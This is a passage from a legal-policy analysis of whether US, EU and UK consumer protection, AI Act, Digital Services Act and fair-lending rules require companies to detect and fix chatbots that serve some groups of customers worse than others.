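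The third element depends on what the FTC treats as the practice. If the practice is running the chatbot, the benefits may well outweigh the harm, since even the customers it serves worse usually get a correct answer when no pharmacist is available. If the practice is failing to test the chatbot, the only benefit is the money the pharmacy saved. In data security cases, the FTC has long taken the second approach, treating a failure to take reasonable precautions as unfair.

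The FTC did the same in 2023 with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. It alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020. Staff acted on these matches by following customers, searching them, ordering them out or calling the police. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The company's alleged failures included not testing the system's accuracy before using it and not regularly monitoring it afterwards.

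Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use face recognition for five years. If it later adopted a similar system, it would have to assess in writing whether accuracy varied with customers' characteristics, "alone or in combination". Error rates that look acceptable for women and for Black customers may hide a much higher rate for Black women. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *Biased AI systems face the music* that Rite Aid would have to test the system before deployment and at least once a year. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes a further duty to monitor for harms that disproportionately affect people based on race, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid would also have to stop using any system whose risks it could not control.

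Of the American consumer cases discussed here, the Rite Aid case comes closest to a duty to monitor by group. But the order binds only Rite Aid, and no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, before the ban ended, so it never ran the testing programme. The injuries were also far more severe than the harm most wrong chatbot answers cause. The case is a useful precedent for chatbots that give medical or financial advice, but a weak one for those that recommend clothes.

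### Discrimination as an unfair practice

In a few cases the FTC went further and charged discrimination itself as an unfair practice. In 2022 it accused Passport, a group of car dealerships, of charging Black and Latino buyers more. Passport agreed to refund $3.38 million, and Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness* notes that the settlement kept a court from testing the FTC's theory. In 2024 the FTC brought a similar charge against another dealer, Coulter Motor Company, which also settled.

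Commissioners objected each time. Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, accused the majority of turning section 5 into an "undefined antidiscrimination statute". Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the FTC could not give itself a comprehensive civil rights power without authorisation from Congress. Ferguson also dissented from that part of the Coulter case. JD Supra reports that Ferguson and Holyoak noticed that the FTC used the theory against Coulter, which settled, but not against Asbury, a dealer that planned to contest its case.

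The argument for treating discrimination as an unfair practice under section 5 of the FTC Act is that a customer who pays more because of her race suffers an injury she cannot see or avoid, and section 5 contains no exception for injuries that are also discriminatory. Opponents can reply that Congress gave each discrimination statute its own list of protected groups, exemptions and defences, and section 5 has none. Mondaq's *US FTC Announces Landmark Unfair Discrimination Case Against Auto Dealer* warned that the theory could expand federal enforcement "in unpredictable ways". In 2023 a federal court in Texas accepted a similar objection in a case against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose power over unfair practices is worded almost identically.

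The objection seems strong against a claim that any disparity is unfair. It matters less for the pharmacy, because the FTC could rely on the danger of untested medical advice, as it relied on false accusations in Rite Aid. The difference between groups would then be evidence of who was harmed and what testing would have found.

### The FTC's new priorities

The FTC's priorities changed after Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. An FTC policy statement on disparate impact acknowledges the earlier "unfair discrimination" claims and cites the president's instruction that agencies give disparate-impact cases low priority. The FTC has also cancelled a consent order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the commission concluded the order did nothing for consumers and unduly burdened AI innovation. It also reports that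 the White House has told the commission to review all its other orders. The IntelliVision order seems less likely than most to be cancelled, because it concerns a false claim and Ferguson voted for it.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use of its deception power in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws had required the commission to explain when those laws conflict with the FTC Act. Under the proposal, AI companies implicitly promise to pursue their users' objectives as accurately as the technology allows, and a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal breaks that promise. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

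Under the proposal, errors that result from the limits of the technology are not deceptive in themselves, and an unintended quality gap would normally count as such an error. Spencer Fane (2026) notes that a company could still deceive people by understating how often its system makes mistakes. Improving the worse answers should not count as deception, but secretly altering correct ones to make results look equal could.

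The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law as one that appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output, and said that federal regulation overrides state law where the two conflict. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, replies that a company could obey both state and federal law by disclosing what it does to comply with the state law. This reply is strong because a customer who knows how a system works has not been deceived about it. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, also doubts that state AI laws generally make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. EPIC denies that following these laws is deceptive, and EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC's proposal would make the agency a judge of acceptable speech. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

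Moriarty also points out that a future commission could use the same reasoning for other implied promises. It might argue, for example, that a chatbot open to the public implicitly promises to work about equally well for all its users. The FTC's 1984 decision in *International Harvester* makes that argument harder. The manufacturer had failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray from its tractors. The commission found this conduct unfair, but refused to treat pure silence as deception because almost any product could then be deceptive. For the same reason, silence about a known quality gap fits unfairness better than deception.

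### State attorneys general

Most states have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, which their attorneys general can enforce whatever the FTC's priorities are. Massachusetts advised in April 2024 that its consumer law forbids falsely claiming that an AI system is free from bias. California's attorney general gave a similar warning in January 2025. Oregon went further in its December 2024 guidance, warning companies that they may be liable for failing to disclose a known material defect in an AI product. On that view, a developer that knew its model did badly with some dialects could be liable if it sold the model without disclosing this.

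Texas brought the case that comes closest to addressing a language model's accuracy, against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' records. Pieces advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations", or invented statements, below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. The settlement did not require Pieces to compare the product's accuracy across groups of patients.

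Utah, Texas and Arkansas have acted against Snap over its My AI chatbot. According to Moriarty, they allege that the company called the chatbot safe and age-appropriate although it gave children dangerous advice. These cases concern safety, but states could bring the same kind of claim against a company that promised good service to everyone and did not deliver it. In a 2025 settlement with a student lender, Massachusetts also used its consumer law against disparities.

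### Misleading answers under EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers what a business tells consumers before, during and after a sale. It bans misleading statements likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy something or cancel a contract. The Court of Justice applied it strictly in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for his subscription, so he paid two providers for the same period. The Court held that the statement could be a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional, it concerned only one customer, and he could have checked the date himself.

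When a company's chatbot gives a customer the wrong cancellation date, the error is hard to distinguish from the same mistake by a clerk. To bring a complaint, the customer does not need to belong to a particular group or know how other customers were treated. If the chatbot is wrong more often for one group than for another, the company may be in breach towards the misinformed customers in both groups, but the difference in error rates is not a separate breach under consumer protection law. The company therefore could not defend itself by making the answers equally bad for everyone.

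The directive also has a general clause for practices that are not misleading or aggressive. A practice is unfair if it falls below "professional diligence", the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of the trader, and is likely to distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. The German branch of the pharmacy might fall below this standard if it let a chatbot advise on medicines without checking that the chatbot understood the ways customers commonly write. Distortion is harder to show because the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, may be someone the chatbot serves well.

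Courts depart from the average-consumer standard in two cases. If a business aims a practice at a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group, so a Turkish-language chatbot has to work for Turkish speakers. Courts also take the perspective of an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the problem. Older customers and people with aphasia fit this description. It is less clear that fluent speakers of a minority dialect do, though the European Commission's guidance treats the list of reasons as open. Courts and authorities may also demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat the claims as false if the trader provides none. A company that advertises equal accuracy therefore has much the same reason to test as in IntelliVision.

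### Faulty digital services and defective products

The Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers rights against the seller of a faulty digital service, such as a chatbot subscription. It can also apply when a consumer provides personal data instead of money. It does not cover healthcare or financial services, or an ordinary service that the business merely delivers digitally. It therefore covers a paid tutoring chatbot but often not a shop's free help chatbot.

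The service must have the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that the consumer may reasonably expect, taking into account the trader's public statements. Suppose a pupil pays for a tutoring chatbot that often misunderstands her variety of German. The trader might argue that this weakness is normal because all such chatbots have it. She could answer that the trader advertised help for every pupil without mentioning the weakness. Nobody has settled how courts should choose between these arguments, and the trader's would get weaker as competing products improved.

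If a fault appears during a subscription, the seller has to prove that the service met the required standard. The customer can ask for a repair and, if that fails, for a lower price or an end to the contract. A seller can exclude a particular shortcoming only if it specifically told the customer about the shortcoming and the customer separately accepted it. To use that exception for a quality gap, the seller would first have to know the gap existed.

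The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted personal data. It does not cover most of the harm caused by unequal service quality. According to its preamble, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability, so someone who missed a benefit because of a wrong answer could not claim compensation under it.

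The pharmacy customer who fell ill could try, but she would face another obstacle. Under the preamble, information is not a product, and in *Krone* (2021) the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot's maker would compare its answers to the newspaper's advice, and she would reply that the software itself had malfunctioned. Her view seems better for a system whose function is to produce correct answers, but no court has yet decided the question. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, which could have helped with other kinds of loss, but withdrew it in 2025.

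The European Commission scheduled the proposal for its next major consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative and addictive design, unfair personalisation, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It also covered the difficulty of reaching a human when a company uses a chatbot. A right to reach a human would help customers whom the chatbot serves badly, but only if they notice the poor service. The consultation did not cover a duty to compare answers across groups.

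### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain kept rules on misleading and unfair practices after leaving the EU, and they are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. For financial firms, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has added the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for older ones. Its central principle is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The firm must also act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives.

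The monitoring rule puts these principles into practice by requiring a firm to look regularly for groups with worse outcomes, find out why and act. The FCA's guidance gives customers in vulnerable circumstances and those who share a protected characteristic as examples of groups to check. The rule does not require identical outcomes and sets no percentage at which a difference becomes too large.

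Firms can choose what evidence to use. The guidance suggests complaints and their causes, customer feedback, reviews of individual files, and data on customer behaviour. At least once a year, the firm's board or equivalent body must receive a report on the monitoring, including any evidence that some customers get worse outcomes and what the firm has done about it. The board has to decide whether customers are getting good outcomes and agree on any further action. The FCA can ask to see the report.

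A bank with a chatbot for overdraft questions would first have to define a good outcome. The share of chats that end without help from staff is a poor measure, because it counts customers who gave up as successes. A better measure would be whether customers received correct and complete information and could then do what they wanted, such as agree on a repayment plan.

Suppose the bank reviews a sample of chats and finds that 90 percent of all customers got a good outcome, but only 78 percent of those who had told the bank about a memory problem did. Staff read the failed chats and see that the chatbot loses track when a customer repeats a question. The bank could pass such conversations to a person and repeat the review a few months later. The board report would give the figures from both reviews and the reason for the change. If the second review still showed a large gap, the board would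 have to decide what else to do, and it could not plausibly tell the FCA that it was unaware of the problem.

The FCA's 2024 review of insurers' monitoring found that many focused more on whether staff had completed a process than on how customers fared. Its review of the first board reports under the Consumer Duty found that some contained little analysis of different types of customer. Comparing groups of customers, the part of the Duty most relevant to gaps in service quality, has therefore been one of the weaker parts in practice.

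### A general duty on the same model

A legislature that wanted all businesses to look for quality gaps could copy several features of the Consumer Duty. None of the American or EU consumer laws has them all. The Duty covers any group, so nobody has to prove that dialect is a proxy for ethnic origin. It applies equally to chatbots and human staff, so a firm cannot escape it by replacing one with the other. It requires the firm, which has the conversations, to find the gaps, and it makes the board responsible for the result.

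The Consumer Duty sets no fixed threshold for gaps in service quality between groups, so a bank can take a two-point gap in fraud advice more seriously than a ten-point gap in questions about opening hours. But a firm can also choose groups and measures that make its service look good, and outsiders cannot easily check because the firm does not have to publish its report. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself. Oversight therefore depends largely on whether the FCA asks firms difficult questions.

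The Duty also relies on conditions that many businesses lack. A bank knows who its customers are, keeps records for years and already answers to a regulator. A clothing shop usually doesn't know who is using its chatbot, so it would have to collect or guess personal details before it could compare groups. A similar duty would be easiest to apply to energy, telephone and health insurance companies, which have account holders and their own regulators. For smaller businesses, it would make more sense to require the chatbot's supplier to test it on different groups and give the results to every business that buys it, since thousands of shops may use the same underlying model.

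## What the EU AI Act requires companies to monitor

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closer than any other EU law to imposing a general duty to look for quality gaps. But the duty covers only "high-risk" systems and starts no earlier than December 2027. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses or if it is part of certain regulated products. Most chatbots fit neither description, and the Act allows but does not require the companies behind them to test for bias.

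The Act's main duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that builds a loan assistant on a model bought from OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, while OpenAI is the provider of the model.

### Which chatbots are high-risk

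The list of sensitive uses is in Annex III of the Act. Five of them matter most for language models:

- **Credit:** evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect fraud.
- **Insurance:** assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance.
- **Public benefits:** evaluating, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential benefits or services, including healthcare.
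- **Education:** deciding admissions, marking work, choosing a pupil's level of education or detecting cheating in tests.
- **Employment:** recruiting staff, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, judging performance, or deciding on promotion and dismissal.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Having a person make the final decision does not take a system off the high-risk list. A provider can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

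The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these rules to chatbots. A chatbot that helps loan applicants with the form is not high-risk, even if it tells them how an answer may affect their chances. One that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim for care benefits is high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. If it only looks up facts such as the claimant's age, and the case handler reviews them, it is exempt. Software for health insurance claims, car insurance or home insurance is not on the high-risk list.

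The Act's list of high-risk uses covers decisions about people, but it leaves out some chatbots whose answers affect those decisions. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk, but the list doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a loan applicant a muddled explanation of "net income", even though she may then enter the wrong figure and be refused the loan.

A benefits chatbot for the public is harder to classify. The closest example in the draft is a tool that uses anonymised data to match people with support services, which is not high-risk because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. A chatbot that tells a woman she does not qualify for a benefit seems to evaluate her eligibility, and she may never apply as a result. Kearney and colleagues found that two models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified.

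General chatbots such as ChatGPT can do almost anything on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including ranking job applicants. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a product that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes those uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) warns that an exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough. For example, it would not help a provider whose advertising showed the chatbot choosing between job candidates. Most providers will presumably exclude high-risk uses clearly, which would keep their chatbots out of the category. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

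A customer who turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must then disclose known limitations and give the customer technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

The German pharmacy's chatbot from the earlier sections is not on the list either, but it could be high-risk as a regulated product. Software that advises individual patients on combining medicines may count as a medical device. If it needs approval from an outside body before sale, it is high-risk.

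### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's chapter on monitoring after sale still applied from August 2026, as originally planned, but it has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

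A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Act does not define what counts as a significant change in design. Replacing the underlying language model probably counts, because it can alter every answer. Developers retire old models quite often, so few chatbots are likely to keep the exemption for long.

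### Testing before launch

Article 10(2), points (f) and (g), requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. These duties cover biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects more groups than the equality directives do, for instance by listing language and social origin, so a provider cannot dismiss a gap in service quality just because no directive protects the group affected.

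A bank that buys a model usually cannot inspect the text the developer trained it on, so it has the most control over its own test data. The test data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will serve. Loan questions written only in flawless German, for example, would not represent customers who learned German as adults. The bank also needs a written agreement with the model's developer specifying the information and technical access the bank will receive.

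The clearest requirement to produce figures for each group is in Annex IV, which lists what a system's technical file must contain. The file must state how accurate the system is for the specific people or groups the provider intends it to be used on, and include the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider can hardly supply this information without testing each group separately.

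The deployer may see less performance information than the provider records in its technical file. Article 13, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the instructions for use to describe performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider could therefore record a low score for non-native speakers in the file and argue that it need not tell the deployer. That argument would be hard to defend if the deployer served many non-native speakers.

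Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but it does not mention consistency between groups. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they define in advance. The Act does not set the thresholds, so one provider might allow a group's accuracy to fall up to 3 percentage points below the average, while another might allow 10 points and have to justify that to the authorities.

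Technical standards are supposed to make these requirements more precise. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18283, on managing bias, and prEN 18284, on dataset quality. An existing international specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. It suits credit scores better than written answers, which can be correct but leave out a fact the customer needed.

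### Monitoring after launch

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means monitoring a system after it is in use. Providers can't just wait for complaints, because they must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 72*).

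Article 72, which requires post-market monitoring, does not mention groups, but the stronger view is that providers have to compare how well a system performs for different groups. Article 9 requires them to use monitoring data to evaluate risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the group figures in the technical file become outdated when the model or its users change. A provider might argue that monitoring overall accuracy is enough because bias belongs to Article 10, which concerns the data used in development. No court has ruled on the question, and the Act sets no monitoring frequency, sample size or maximum gap between groups.

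Providers must base their monitoring on a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced that template with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now adapt the plan more easily to their own organisation. But a binding template could have required comparisons between groups, and without one, regulators will find it harder to object to a plan that omits them.

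Article 26 separately requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. For example, the deployer has to compare error rates by language every quarter if the instructions require it. The deployer has much less guidance when the instructions do not mention groups. It must still suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

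Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to collect enough conversations with members of a small group. The logs also will not normally record which group each user belongs to.

Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit decisions or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if the risks materialise. They must update the assessment when circumstances change. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool does not have to complete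 one.

A bank could write in its Article 27 assessment that customers with limited German may get worse answers and that staff will handle their complaints. The article would not require the bank to measure how much worse those answers are. The assessment is most useful for deciding which groups to include when the bank does measure answer quality.

### When a gap counts as a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises AI products. Under Article 3(49)(c), these include any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The EU's ban on racial discrimination is one of those obligations.

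Suppose a bank's credit assistant interviews and scores applicants, but often misreads a way of stating income that is common in Turkish-influenced German. As a result, applicants of Turkish origin get lower scores than they should. If this is unlawful indirect discrimination, the malfunction has led to a breach of EU law, and the bank must report it, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

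The Act's definition of a serious incident requires "serious harm" for health, property and the environment, but not for fundamental rights. Read literally, it could cover a single unlawful act of discrimination. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gave discriminatory recruitment and credit scoring as examples.

However, a gap is reportable only if it breaks the law, and it is not indirect discrimination if the bank can justify its practice. To report the gap, the bank would have to conclude that its own practice is unjustified, which courts decide case by case. The bank could also argue that a steady difference in error rates is neither an incident nor a malfunction, but that argument is weak in this example because misreading an applicant's income is plainly a malfunction.

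The reporting rule gives companies a reason not to look for gaps in service quality, since they cannot report gaps they do not know about. Providers of high-risk systems have little excuse not to look, because they must actively monitor those systems. Once a provider reports a breach of fundamental rights, the authority must pass the report to the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

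### Permission to use sensitive data

Article 4a took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the duties it supports. It concerns special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age, nationality, language and education are not special categories, so a company can compare users by these traits under ordinary data protection rules.

The restrictions also apply to guesses about a sensitive trait. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be special category data even if they reveal such a trait only indirectly. A company that sorted customers by how Turkish their names looked would probably be processing data on ethnic origin.

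The article's first paragraph allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data for the bias checks that Article 10 requires. Its second paragraph covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk, so a clothing shop could use the data to find out whether its chatbot serves customers of one ethnic origin worse than others. But the second paragraph "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias, and a shop that never checks does not break any rule in the AI Act.

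In both cases, the processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. The company technically limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company controls and documents that access.
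4. The company does not transmit the data to other parties or let them access the data in any other way.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

It also needs an ordinary legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as a legitimate interest.

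Under the first condition, a company has to consider artificial tests before it uses real customers' data. It could run a counterfactual test with invented names, or have a language model play the customers. These tests may not be enough. In the retail study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers did not reveal how much less often the agent succeeded with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company would have a stronger case for using real data if it first ran an artificial test and recorded what it could not measure.

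### Outside auditors and long-term tracking

The fourth condition makes independent audits difficult. Read literally, it prevents a company from giving an auditor a file of conversations labelled by ethnic origin, or even letting the auditor view the file on the company's computers. A company might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not an "other party". The GDPR treats such contractors differently from third parties, but Article 4a does not use the term "third party", so the argument is risky.

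Auditors can work around the restriction by writing the analysis software and having authorised company staff run it. The auditors receive only totals, such as 340 correct answers out of 400 for one group and 380 out of 400 for another. These figures are not personal data if nobody can identify an individual from them. But the auditors have to trust the company's labels and its selection of conversations. Alternatively, auditors can recruit volunteers who explicitly consent to the use of their data. The ban on sharing does not apply in that case because the audit relies on consent under the GDPR instead of Article 4a.

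Under the same condition, the shop cannot send the labelled records to the model's developer. The shop has the conversations, but only the developer can retrain the model. The shop can still tell the developer how large the gap is and write new examples of the questions that fail.

The duty to delete the data makes it harder to check whether a fix lasts. A company that closes a gap in March has to delete the labels it used, even though a new model in June may reopen the gap. It can keep the totals and collect a new sample in June, because the article allows companies to look for "possible" biases as well as known ones. But comparing two samples is less precise than putting the same labelled customers' questions to both models, which the company can no longer do. With 400 conversations from each group in each sample, a fall in the gap from 10 percentage points to 6 could be due to chance.

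Properly anonymised questions would avoid this problem because the rules on personal data would not apply to them. But a message that describes a rare illness and a small town could still identify someone after names are removed. A company could instead have staff write new questions with the same grammar and difficulty as the originals, and keep those as a permanent test.

These restrictions protect people, because a list of customers by ethnic origin or religion could do great harm if it leaked or someone used it for another purpose. But they favour occasional checks by the company itself over continuous monitoring that outsiders can verify.

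### Developers of the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models. Where applicable, this documentation covers how developers looked for identifiable biases in their training data. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

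Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify.

An ordinary quality gap fits the Act's definition of systemic risk badly, because the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model answers badly in Yorùbá because it lacks a capability. In the *NaijaFacts* test, the weaker models lost far more accuracy in Yorùbá than the strongest ones did. Discrimination by a highly capable model that screens millions of job applicants would fit the definition better.

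The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on this list, and an appendix mentions non-discrimination only as one example to consider when developers look for other systemic risks. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, had listed large-scale discrimination as a separate systemic risk.

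A developer that decided to treat discrimination as a systemic risk would also have to assign responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Few developers are likely to take these steps for a ten-point gap in the quality of answers about refunds.

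### Who can demand the evidence

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this description. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities normally still supervise a shop that uses another company's chatbot or a bank's credit system.

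The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and provide access to it, and require the company to preserve data. It can appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses to cooperate faces periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. Fines for breaking the Act's main rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Office cannot penalise the provider of an ordinary chatbot for failing to compare service quality across groups, because the Act does not require the provider to do so.

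Article 77 lets equality bodies obtain evidence that individual claimants usually lack. They can ask the responsible authority for any documentation they need for their work that a company keeps under the Act. For a credit assistant, this could include the accuracy figures for each group. If the documents do not show whether the system broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. A shop's chatbot will usually have no such documents to request, although equality bodies keep their powers under other laws.

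### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty on the largest online services, whether or not their AI is high-risk. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. At least once a year, these companies must assess systemic risks from their services, including the effects of their algorithms on the right to non-discrimination. The assessment must take regional and linguistic factors into account. The companies must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

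Amazon's marketplace is a designated platform, so the duty can extend to Rufus, its shopping assistant, which gave a worse answer to a question in African American English. Amazon would have good reason to check whether Rufus also gives worse answers in some varieties of German or French. But the law sets no test or metric for this, and a company could conclude that a poor answer about a jacket is too minor to count as a systemic risk.

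OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. The Commission said it was assessing the figures. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company that it has designated the service, not when the service passes the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of designated services. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act expressly provide for AI systems that are themselves very large platforms or search engines, and make the Digital Services Act's risk assessment the starting point for examining them.

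### Duties for different kinds of chatbot

All the chatbots in the table must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Users cannot learn from this notice whether the chatbot serves other people better. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports on the Commission's guidelines for the Act's transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

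| Chatbot | High-risk? | Duty to look for quality gaps | Related duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Usually not, if the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses | None under the AI Act; yearly risk assessment under the Digital Services Act if designated | Systemic-risk assessment by the developers of the most capable models |
| Shop assistant | No | None under the AI Act; yearly risk assessment if it belongs to a designated platform | None specific to quality gaps |
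| Credit adviser that assesses applicants | Yes; duties start on 2 December 2027 | Examine data for bias, record accuracy by group and monitor performance in use | Rights impact assessment; serious-incident reports |
| Credit adviser that only explains the form | No | None | None specific to quality gaps |
| Benefits assistant that evaluates eligibility | Yes; duties start on 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for unchanged older systems | Examine data for bias, record accuracy by group and monitor performance in use | Rights impact assessment; serious-incident reports |

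## What credit, insurance and housing enforcement teaches

American regulators have for decades compared how lenders treat different groups of customers, and their cases are the best guide to how monitoring for quality gaps might work. Most of these cases concern decisions, such as refusing a loan or charging a higher interest rate. A few concern what staff told customers, how much effort they made to help and how long customers had to wait. These few are the closest precedents for a chatbot that gives some people worse answers.

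### Unequal help from people

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate in "any aspect of a credit transaction" on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act adds disability and family status.

These laws cover what a lender tells people as well as what it decides. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many American banks. *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), a chapter of its manual for examiners, lists things a lender may not do because of a prohibited factor such as race. One is to provide different information or services about credit availability, application procedures or lending standards. People ask bank chatbots about these subjects. A chatbot that explained the application procedure less fully to people with names typical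 of Black Americans would closely fit this description.

Unequal help matters most for borderline applicants. A strong applicant gets the loan without help, but a borderline one may need a loan officer to suggest paying off a credit card first or explaining an old late payment. If officers do this mainly for white applicants, those applicants' files end up stronger, and the refusals of Black applicants look justified. A bank that compared only its decisions on similar files would miss the discrimination. The same could happen if a chatbot helped some applicants complete the form but not others.

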